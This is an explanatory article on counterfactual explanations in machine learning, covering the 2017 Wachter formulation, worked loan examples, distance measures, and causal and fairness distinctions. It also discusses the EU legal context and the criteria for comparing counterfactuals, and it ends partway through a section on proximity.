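# Counterfactual explanations in machine learning: the original formulation, the criteria for a good one, and how the criteria conflict

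## What is a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input to a machine learning model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. It explains one output at a time and is one of the tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Most later work starts from the formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000. The explanation she gets is that her income was the reason, and that the bank would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000.

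Part of the appeal of such a sentence is that it leaves out the model's internal variables. A modern model can contain millions of these, which depend on one another, and a layperson has little hope of reasoning about them. The loan sentence ties the decision to facts outside the model, which the applicant already knows and can check. Wachter and colleagues were writing about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, and about people subject to automated decisions. These people may want to understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again.

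Suppose the bank's model uses two features (the pieces of information that make up an input): annual income and the number of open loans. The score is income in thousands of pounds minus five points for each open loan, and the model accepts anyone who scores at least 35. The applicant earns £30,000 and has two open loans, so she scores 20 and is refused. Her record, $x = (30, 2)$, is the factual instance, and the refusal is the model's output, $f(x)$. If she earned £45,000 and still had two loans, she would score 35 and be accepted. This changed record, $x' = (45, 2)$, is the counterfactual instance. The decision boundary separates the inputs that the model accepts from those it refuses. Here it is the line where the score is exactly 35, and $x'$ lies on it.

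The explanation is the sentence that the applicant reads, and it is derived from the record. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explicitly distinguishes the two and derives the explanation by subtracting $x$ from $x'$, keeping the nonzero entries, and stating them in words. For the applicant, the difference is $(15, 0)$, which reads as "if your income had been £15,000 higher". With images, the altered picture can serve as the explanation. The template of Wachter and colleagues also includes the condition that "all other variables had remained constant". Much of the confusion with causal claims comes from this condition.

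Writers define "counterfactual" differently. Freiesleben reserves the word for an input with a different output at the smallest possible distance from the factual instance, and calls any other input with a different output an "alternative". *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes in a footnote that people in explainable AI use the word more loosely, for any point with a different outcome. The looser use is convenient because it allows counterfactuals to be compared by how close they are to the factual instance.

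### Feature attribution

Much of explainable AI explains an output by assigning a number to each feature, an approach called feature attribution. Its two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a linear model to the complex one near the instance, and SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is roughly the change in the output when the feature's actual value is added to a set of other known values, averaged over all such sets.

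Suppose the average applicant at the made-up bank earns £42,000 and has one open loan, which gives a score of 37. The refused applicant scored 17 points less. The Shapley values attribute 12 of those points to her income and 5 to her loans. They fully account for the gap between her score and the average, which may be what an engineer checking the model wants, but they do not show her what would have been enough to get the loan. She could work that out from the weights and the threshold because this model is so simple, but she could not do the same with a neural network.

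Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example from literature on the psychology of explanation to show why giving each feature one weight can be awkward. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings would not change their mind, since a bee can lose a wing. Learning that it has two might persuade them that it is a fly, and only eight legs together with no wings would persuade them that it is a spider. No single pair of weights captures how much the belief depends on legs and wings, because the effect of a change depends on its size and on what else changes with it. A counterfactual explanation avoids assigning weights by describing one alternative creature that would have been classified differently.

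The two kinds of explanation also fail differently. An attribution from a fitted linear model is an approximation, and someone has to know where it stops being accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be exact, but it is only one data point and may have little to do with what the recipient cares about. The two kinds can also disagree about which features matter. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which uses data from oil and gas exploration, reports that some features ranked highly by LIME or SHAP did not keep that rank when counterfactuals were used to score how necessary and how sufficient each feature was for the output. It also reports that LIME and SHAP can rank the same features in completely different orders.

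### Causal counterfactuals

Outside explainable AI, a counterfactual is usually a claim about what would have happened in the world, for example that a headache would have gone away without aspirin. Evaluating such a claim requires assumptions about what causes what, usually expressed as a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each observable variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some unobserved background factors. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation in three steps, which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, abduction, is to infer the background factors from what actually happened. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable being changed with a fixed value. The third, prediction, is to solve the remaining equations with the same background factors.

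For the same applicant, we now assume that people have one open loan for every £15,000 of income, plus or minus a personal inclination to borrow. She has two loans and earns £30,000, so in the abduction step we infer that her inclination is zero. In the action step, we set her income to £45,000. In the prediction step, we calculate that she would have three loans and a score of $45 - 15 = 30$, so she would be refused again.

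According to the counterfactual explanation, she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This is correct, and so is the causal counterfactual, but they describe different situations. The explanation keeps the number of loans at two, as its template requires, and gives the model's output for that record. The causal counterfactual first lets the extra income affect the rest of her life. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their statements don't capture such effects. They liken the model's output to a belief, and their statements describe only what the belief depends on, whether or not it reflects reality. In one of their footnotes, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. That trust would disappear if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have no effect on trustworthiness.

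Freiesleben calls these the model level and the real-world level. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) makes the same distinction between the prediction $\hat{Y}$ and the true outcome $Y$. The prediction is always an effect of the features, because the model computes it from them, but the true outcome may cause the features or share a cause with them. For example, a disease causes symptoms, and a model predicts the disease from those symptoms. Changing the symptoms in the record changes the prediction but does not make the patient healthier. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) gives a similar warning about stroke risk and adds that the loan example is subtle. This seems to be because the bank acts on the model's output, so a different output would have led to a different decision, though it would not have made the applicant more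 likely to repay.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, place counterfactual explanations on the top rung of Pearl's "ladder of causation", where questions such as the one about the aspirin belong, but Mittelstadt and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations are not equivalent to the counterfactuals on that rung. The most charitable reading is that a counterfactual explanation makes a causal claim only about the model, whose inputs do determine its output.

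### Counterfactual fairness

The similar name invites another confusion. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in the same year as the loan example, is a condition on models and does not explain anything. A prediction is fair to a person, on their definition, if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. Suppose that her protected trait (race, say) has the value $a$ and her other features have the values $x$. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction she would have received with the trait at $a'$. The condition is that for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the trait,

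$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a).$$

To find $\hat{Y}_{a'}$, one sets the trait to $a'$ and uses the structural causal model to work out how the other features change as a result. *Counterfactual Fairness* shows why these changes matter with an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that prices by colour alone doesn't use race as an input, but if one of these drivers had been of another race, with the same temperament, the car might well have been another colour and the premium lower. The pricing is therefore unfair. In a linear version of the example, the insurer can fix this by adding race to the inputs, because race and colour together recover the aggressiveness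 that the insurer wanted to measure.

Counterfactual fairness requires the output to stay the same under a given change to the person, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with a given change in the output and looks for a change in the input that produces it. A counterfactual explanation can still bear on fairness. Wachter and colleagues note that if the closest counterfactual instance changes a person's race, the decision depended on race. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, the sentence about the applicant's income does not mention her loans, although the model counts them.

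### Many counterfactuals for one decision

The explanation could just as well have included her loans. With one loan instead of two she would have needed £40,000, and with none £35,000. The records $(45, 2)$, $(40, 1)$ and $(35, 0)$ all lie on the decision boundary, and the model would also accept a region of records beyond it. A boundary is a line or a surface, and one can usually cross it at many places. The person may also welcome several different outcomes, each with its own region.

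Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size. If clearing a loan counts for the same as £10,000 of extra income, $(45, 2)$ is the closest of the three. If it counts for £2,000, the closest is $(35, 0)$. At £5,000 all three are equally close, so, as Freiesleben notes, even the closest counterfactual need not be unique. The problem predates machine learning. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds, and Lewis admitted that closeness between worlds was the weak point of this account.

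One decision can have many counterfactual explanations, which researchers in explainable AI call the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The explanations can also seem to conflict to the person who receives them, as when one attributes a loan refusal to income and another attributes it partly to debt. One can present several explanations that differ from each other, which Wachter and colleagues often prefer, or select one by its relevance or by a standard that the user sets. Freiesleben considers it an open question how many to give, and which. Both approaches need a rule for choosing, and researchers have turned this choice into an optimisation problem with a growing list of criteria for what makes one counterfactual better than another.

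A person who wants to act on the explanation also needs to know how to bring about the changes it describes. Recourse is the set of actions that would take her from the factual to the counterfactual instance. In Freiesleben's version of the loan case, the applicant needs a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Meeting both conditions may take her five years, and by then the bank may refuse her because of her age or may have switched to a different model. Working out recourse therefore requires some knowledge of how the features affect one another, which a structural causal model supplies.

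### Decisions in sequence

The loan model receives a record and returns one answer. Other systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which they act next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such systems, called agents, by trial and error. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a small grid on which an agent has to pick up a key of any colour, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on them carries a small chance of a large penalty.

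The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has the following elements:

- States are the situations in which the agent can find itself. On the grid, a state has to include the agent's position and the key that it carries.
- Actions are the moves open to the agent, such as a step to the right.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier matters once these two are known.
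- Rewards are numbers that the agent receives along the way, positive for opening the lock and negative for an accident on the ice.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i.$$

If the lock is three steps away and gives a reward of 10, the steps before it give no reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

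The agent learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, so it closely resembles the loan model, taking in a list of features and producing a single output. Gajcin and Dusparic call the two identical at this level of description, and researchers have already applied LIME and SHAP to agents because of this resemblance. Counterfactual explanations carry over in the same way, with the state replacing the applicant's record and the action replacing the bank's answer. For example, an explanation of why the agent stepped right might be that it would have stepped left with the red key in place of the blue one.

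"Counterfactual" also has a causal sense, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a causal counterfactual as a question about what would have followed in one particular episode if a single decision had been different and the background circumstances had stayed the same. On the grid, this means changing an action and working out its consequences, whereas in the explanation with the red key we change the state and find the action that the policy would pick there.

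## How did the 2017 proposal define and compute one?

When Wachter and colleagues made their proposal, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it did not. The word "explanation" appears in the regulation only once, in a recital, which is an introductory passage without binding force. Even a binding right would have covered few cases, because the relevant rules apply only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In practice, complex models are also hard to explain to a layperson, and companies do not want to reveal trade secrets or help applicants game the system.

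Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that explaining a decision means showing how the model works. Wachter and colleagues started from what the person might want to do with an explanation, and set three aims: understanding the decision, contesting it, and getting a different one next time. The sentence about the £45,000 income can serve all three. It tells the loan applicant that her income mattered. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she has grounds to object, and if the record is right, she knows roughly what pay rise would make it worth applying again. Without such a sentence, she would have to look for errors without knowing which records to check. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues interpret it as not requiring a company to say which records influenced the decision, and the company may hold tens of thousands of them.

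Wachter and colleagues called their explanations "unconditional" because they wanted companies to give them whether or not the GDPR's conditions applied. A person could ask for one after a favourable or unfavourable decision, even if a human took part in it. The company would compute the explanation when it made the decision, or keep a copy of the model to compute it later.

### Where the idea came from

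The definition adapts an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Philosophers have proposed that a true belief must be sensitive to count as knowledge, meaning that if $p$ were false, the person would not believe $p$. Wachter and colleagues replaced the first $p$ with $q$, so that if $q$ were false, the person would not believe $p$. When this holds, $q$ explains why she believes $p$. In the loan example, the model takes the place of the believer, $p$ is the low score, and $q$ is the fact that the applicant earns £30,000.

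Philosophers evaluate the sensitivity condition in the nearest possible worlds where $p$ is false, and here the proposal draws on David Lewis. Lewis needed closeness to decide whether a counterfactual statement was true, whereas Wachter and colleagues use it mostly to choose among statements that are all true of the model. For example, the bank would also have accepted the applicant on £60,000 or £100,000. In a footnote, they say that philosophers have long debated how to measure closeness without agreeing, and they leave the question to future work.

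Early AI systems already gave similar explanations. A rule-based system might explain that it recommended a tax cut because inflation was high and the country had a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues point out that this can be rewritten as two counterfactuals: the system would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, nor if there had been no deficit. But the old systems left people to decide when inflation counts as high. A counterfactual for a modern model covers that step too, because it runs from the raw inputs to the final output.

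The closest precedent in machine learning was David Martens and Foster Provost's work on document classification. Their method removed words from a web page until the classifier no longer labelled the page "adult". According to Wachter and colleagues, it was the only earlier work in the field that shared their interest in changing the input to change the result. The method could only delete words, though, and was hard to extend to adding words or to quantities such as income.

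Most other researchers explained decisions with local approximations, as LIME does. Wachter and colleagues illustrated the problem with this on a curve with one input variable, asking which value of the variable would give a score of −10 or lower. They fitted four straight lines at the same point on the curve, each over a different range. One line implied that −2.5 would work, but the true score there was 91.5. Another led to a value near 0.9, a local peak, and the other two implied that the score could only be 0. The counterfactual gave 2.15, which was correct. Wachter and colleagues added that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

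### The objective

Training a model means adjusting its weights $w$ until its outputs fit the training data. To find a counterfactual instance, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the factual instance, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, and $y'$ is the output the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the candidate's output is from $y'$, and the distance function $d$ measures how far the candidate is from the factual instance. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance.

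The maximum over $\lambda$ turns the target into a requirement. If a candidate's output differs from $y'$ at all, raising $\lambda$ can make the expression arbitrarily large. If the output equals $y'$, the squared term is zero and only the distance remains. The expression is therefore smallest at the nearest input whose output is exactly $y'$. A computer cannot raise $\lambda$ to infinity, so Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, then increase $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

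The made-up bank from the loan example shows how this goes. The applicant scores 20 and needs 35. Hold her two loans fixed, let $\Delta$ be the extra income in thousands of pounds, and let the distance be $\Delta/10$. The expression to minimise is then

$$\lambda\,(15 - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta}{10},$$

and its minimum is at $\Delta = 15 - \frac{1}{20\lambda}$, provided that $\lambda$ is large enough for this to be positive. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the answer is £10,000 of extra income, which leaves her at 30 points and still refused. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it is £14,500, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is £14,950. The search gets ever closer to £15,000 without arriving, so a bank that wants to give her a figure it will honour should round up or aim slightly beyond the threshold.

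A neural network has no such formula for the minimum. The search starts from a random $x'$, calculates how the expression would respond to a small change in each feature, adjusts $x'$ slightly to lower the expression, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, and reported that any optimiser capable of training the model seemed to work equally well. The calculation uses the gradient of the model's output, which the bank can compute and the applicant normally cannot. "Without opening the black box" therefore applies to the recipient of the explanation, while whoever produces it still needs good access to the model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could offer an interface through which individuals or auditors request counterfactuals.

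A downhill search can also end in a local minimum, a dip that is not the deepest one. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different random starting points and keep the best result. Each of the other dips is a different way of getting the desired output, so one can offer them to the person as alternatives. This provides several explanations with little extra computation, but the objective has no term that makes the runs end in different places, so how varied the explanations are depends on chance.

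### Measuring distance

The objective leaves $d$ open, and this choice decides which explanation the person gets. For the loan applicant, everything depended on how many pounds of income count for the same as one loan. Wachter and colleagues take the exchange rate from the data. They add up the absolute differences between the two records, which mathematicians call the $L_1$ or Manhattan distance, after dividing each one by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

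$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k = \mathrm{median}_j \bigl|X_{j,k} - \mathrm{median}_l(X_{l,k})\bigr|.$$

$X_{j,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $j$ in the dataset. The MAD of a feature is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the feature's median.

Suppose the bank's data consist of five people who earn £15,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £105,000. The median is £30,000, the incomes differ from it by £15,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £75,000, and the MAD is therefore £10,000. The five people have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 open loans, which gives a MAD of 1. One loan therefore counts as much as £10,000 of income. The distance from the applicant's record is 1.5 for $(45, 2)$, 2 for $(40, 1)$ and 2.5 for $(35, 0)$, so she gets the explanation that changes only her income.

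Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD over the more common standard deviation because extreme values affect it less. The standard deviation of the five incomes is about £33,000. If the top earner made £1 million, the MAD would still be £10,000, but the standard deviation would rise to about £390,000, so dividing by it would make changes in income add very little to the distance.

The 2017 proposal used absolute differences rather than squared ones because they tend to produce sparse answers, which change few features. In the loan model, each £10,000 of extra income adds one unit of distance and raises the score by 10 points, while each loan the applicant clears adds one unit and raises it by 5. With absolute differences these rates are constant, so the nearest record changes only income. With squared differences, the first small change to any feature adds almost no distance, so spreading the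 change across features gives a smaller total. If we divide by the same two MADs and square, the nearest record that scores 35 has £12,000 more income and 0.6 fewer loans. That answer is harder to read, and it leaves her with 1.4 loans, which is impossible.

The weighting has two weaknesses. If more than half of the people in the data share the same value of a feature, as often happens with yes/no features, the MAD is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. The MAD also measures how much people differ, which may have little to do with how easily a person can change. For example, ages vary widely in most populations, so a change of several years would count as small. Wachter and colleagues describe their distance as a sensible first choice that others should refine for the person and the task.

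### Law school grades and diabetes

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on two datasets. The figures below come from the March 2018 revision, which has the layout of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, where the article was published that May. Its law-school tables differ from those in the first preprint of 2017, so figures quoted from the preprint may not match.

The law-school data contain each student's race, grade-point average before law school, and score on the LSAT, the American entrance exam. Fairness researchers often use them because models trained on them tend to be biased against black students. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, to predict the average grade in the first year. They scaled the predictions so that 0 represented an average student, and asked what would have to change for each of five students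 to get a predicted score of 0. They repeated this with three distance functions: the plain squared distance, the squared distance normalised by the standard deviation, and the $L_1$ distance weighted by the MAD.

| Student (predicted score) | Original grades / LSAT | Plain squared distance | Normalised squared distance | $L_1$ distance with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white (0.17) | 3.1 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 34.0 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
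| 2, white (0.54) | 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| 3, black (−0.77) | 3.3 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 28.9 | 3.4 / 33.4 | 3.3 / 33.5 |
| 4, black (−0.83) | 2.4 / 28.5 | 4.8 / 29.4 | 2.6 / 35.7 | 2.4 / 35.8 |
| 5, white (−0.57) | 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

All of the counterfactual instances in the table are white, including those for the two black students.

With the plain distance, the counterfactuals change the grades drastically and barely change the exam score. This distance counts one point of grade average the same as one point on the exam, although grades span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. The results include impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. After normalisation, the grades stay within 0.2 of their original values and the exam score changes instead. (The printed formula divides each squared difference by the standard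 deviation rather than its square, so it only partly corrects for scale.) With the $L_1$ distance, the grades do not change at all. The model, the students and the target were the same throughout, so a student who asked why she got her score would have been told mostly about her grades or only about her exam, depending on the distance function, and both answers would have been correct about the model.

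The search also treated race as an ordinary number. In the data, 0 means white and 1 means black, but the first results with the plain distance gave the five students values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. Limiting race to the range between 0 and 1 would still have allowed fractions. Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result, which is the one in the table. This works well for a single feature with two values, but trying every combination of ten such features would take 1,024 runs.

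From the final results, the first student learns that she would have had an average predicted score if her LSAT had been 34.0. The third learns that she would have had one if her LSAT had been 33.5 and she had been white. She cannot act on this, but it is evidence that the model used her race, and she might be able to contest the prediction on that basis. The explanations for the three white students don't mention race, even though the same model produced their scores. The first two students were already above average, so their explanations describe how to get a lower predicted score and are useful only for understanding the prediction.

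The second dataset concerns women of Pima heritage and their risk of diabetes. The network had the same hidden layers but eight inputs, including age, number of pregnancies and body mass index, and it gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to be different for a score of 0.5. They used the $L_1$ distance with the MAD and kept every variable within its range in the training data. The article gives results for three women. For two of them, only the serum insulin level two hours after the test had to change, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. The third needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three counterfactuals scored 0.51, presumably because the search stopped when it was close enough to 0.5.

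Wachter and colleagues compare these sentences to the way doctors already talk about risk factors, such as a body mass index above 40. The comparison seems fair in form. The experiments provide limited evidence because they cover only eight people and two small networks, and nobody checked whether a patient or a student could understand or use the answers. They do show that ordinary training software can produce short explanations of this kind, and that a careless choice of distance measure produces nonsense.

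### What the authors conceded

The method treats the variables as independent, an assumption Wachter and colleagues call naive. For example, it allows a woman's number of pregnancies to change while her age stays the same. They defend the assumption partly because an accurate causal model of age, pregnancies and body mass index would be extremely hard to build and to explain to a layperson, though they accept that doctors choosing a treatment might benefit from one.

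Their other defence is that people can use a counterfactual to check their data for errors. If someone mistyped the applicant's income, her number of loans did not change as a result, so it is reasonable to treat errors as independent. The $L_1$ distance even has a natural interpretation here. Suppose that the error $e_k$ in each feature follows a Laplace distribution, with probability density proportional to $\exp(-|e_k|/b_k)$. The negative logarithm of the probability of a whole set of errors is then, apart from a constant,

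$$\sum_k \frac{|e_k|}{b_k}.$$

With $b_k = \mathrm{MAD}_k$, this is exactly the 2017 proposal's distance. So if the bank's record contains errors and the bank would have approved the loan given the true record, the nearest counterfactual instance is the most likely true record. The choice of $b_k$ is the weak point, because there is no obvious reason why typing errors in incomes should be larger when incomes vary more.

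This defence works better for contesting a decision than for changing the next one. Wachter and colleagues admit that side effects, such as those of a change of career, can make a counterfactual a poor guide to the next application. Later critics have based causal objections on this point. To keep the advice from going out of date, Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bank could freeze the model for an applicant, or promise her the loan by contract if she meets the stated terms within a certain time.

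Even if the model doesn't change, the applicant can easily infer too much from a counterfactual. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, where he and Wachter worked, Mittelstadt gave the example of someone who learns that he would have got a loan with an income of £35,000. He may assume that any higher income would also be enough, but the model might refuse him above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket. For the same reason, Mittelstadt advised against combining several counterfactuals into a chart of acceptable applicants, except for simple linear models.

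Wachter and colleagues also warned that the nearest input may be one that could not exist. Image classifiers can change their answer after alterations that are almost invisible to people, called adversarial perturbations, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They concluded that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close. The objective has no term for this. Keeping the diabetes variables within their observed ranges rules out impossible values, but not unrealistic combinations of ordinary ones. For images and similar data, they thought that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations until researchers found better ways to describe what real examples look like.

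### The law since 2018

As Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR, counterfactual explanations would go beyond what it required. Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and they took this to mean a general overview of the system, which a company could provide with standard notices and icons. Article 22 gives the person a right to contest the decision, but they found no explicit link between the two articles.

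The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read the regulation differently, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the company had arrived at the assessment. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority enforcing that decision saw no need for the company to add anything, and CK went to court again. The court, in Vienna, appointed an expert, who thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a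 list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The Court made the link to Article 22 that Wachter and colleagues had found missing, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

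The Court then came close to describing a counterfactual explanation. It said that the Viennese court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is optional. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that it "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment does not require the smallest variation or specify how many to give. It does require that the person can understand which of her data the company used, and a single counterfactual names only the data that it changes. The loan applicant who reads about her income would not learn that the bank had also considered her loans, so a cautious bank would add a list of the data it used.

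A company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must then show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade association for financial services about the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The association's members may find counterfactuals appealing because these explanations disclose less about a model than most others do.

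The ruling covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so it doesn't require the unconditional explanations that Wachter and colleagues wanted. Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, could fill part of the gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision with significant adverse effects on them, though only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The explanation must cover the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the procedure. A counterfactual could help with the main elements, but the company would have to explain the system's role separately. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article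 86 concerns the same category of systems, so it seems unlikely to have much effect before then.

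## What makes one counterfactual better than another?

The 2017 objective combines two criteria, the desired output and a small distance from the factual instance. Researchers have since added others, mostly because the nearest input can be one that nobody could reach or that could not exist. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviews 39 papers and builds the main additions into the 2017 formula. It restricts the search to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of inputs that the person could bring about, and it adds a penalty $g(x' - x)$ for changing many features and a penalty $l(x'; X)$ for straying from the training data $X$. By a count of its table of 29 methods, 18 are designed to change few features, 11 keep the result close to real data, 10 take account of what a person can or would rather change, 8 can return several counterfactuals, and only 3 use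 causal relations between features.

Papers that agree on the criteria can still measure them differently, and the differences matter even in a very small example. Take another made-up bank, which looks at income and savings. Its records give both in standard deviations from the average, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The correlation between them is 0.8, which means that people with high incomes usually have high savings too. The bank approves a loan when

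$$3 \cdot \text{income} + 4 \cdot \text{savings} \ge 10.$$

An applicant with average income and average savings is at $(0, 0)$ and scores 0, so the bank refuses her. Three candidates for her counterfactual instance, $A = (1.2, 1.6)$, $B = (0, 2.5)$ and $C = (1.40, 1.45)$, each score exactly 10.

### Validity

A counterfactual instance is valid if the model really gives it the desired output. If it doesn't, the explanation is simply false. For a single instance the answer is yes or no, and A, B and C all pass. Researchers usually report validity for a whole method, as the share of $n$ people for whom it works:

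$$\text{Validity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x'_i) = y'\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Definitions of validity vary. *FlowCF* (2026) divides the number of valid counterfactuals by the number of people whose decisions needed explaining, whereas Verma and colleagues divide it by the number of counterfactuals generated. If a method finds valid counterfactuals for 50 of 100 applicants and returns nothing for the others, its validity is 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) treat missing answers separately, as a matter of coverage. They point out that American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusals, so a method that cannot explain every refusal is useless to them.

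Validity also affects the other scores. *FlowCF* averages sparsity and proximity over valid counterfactuals only. *CONFEX* (2025) also leaves out the invalid ones, although it flags any method whose validity is below 90%. Leaving them out is reasonable, since the distance to a point that doesn't get the desired prediction means little. But a method that succeeds only for applicants near the decision boundary will then appear to find closer counterfactuals than a method that also succeeds for applicants farther away.

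A yes-or-no test of validity loses information when a model returns a number or a probability. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses the average absolute gap between the predicted and desired values when the output is continuous. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores validity by degree when the model gives probabilities, so a 99% chance of approval scores higher than a 51% chance.

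### Proximity

Proximity is the closeness of the counterfactual instance to the factual one. Verma and colleagues explain its purpose with an applicant who needs $10,000 more income. A raise of $50,000 would also get her the loan, but it would be poor advice. The two most common distances are

$$L_1 = \sum_k |x_k - x'_k| \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - x'_k)^2}.$$

$L_1$ adds up the changes, and $L_2$ is the straight-line distance between the two records.

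Neither has an obvious meaning for categories such as occupation. Gower's distance handles these by giving each feature a difference between 0 and 1 and taking the average over all $m$ features:

$$d_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \begin{cases} |x_k - x'_k| / R_k & \text{for a number} \\ 0 & \text{for an unchanged category} \\ 1 & \text{for a changed category.} \end{cases}$$

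$R_k$ is the feature's range, from lowest to highest value in the data. Brughmans and colleagues use almost the same distance, but add the differences without averaging. In both versions, a change of occupation adds as much to the distance as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest. *CEL* instead combines the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) with a count of changed categories, and weights the two parts by the number of features of each kind.

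For the loan applicant, the choice of distance decides which candidate is closest:

| Candidate | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Gower, both ranges 5 | Gower, income range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.2, 1.6) | 2.80 | **2.00** | 0.280 | 0.220 |
| B (0, 2.5) | **2.50** | 2.50 | **0.250** | 0.250 |
| C (1.40, 1.45) | 2.85 | 2.02 | 0.285 | **0.215** |

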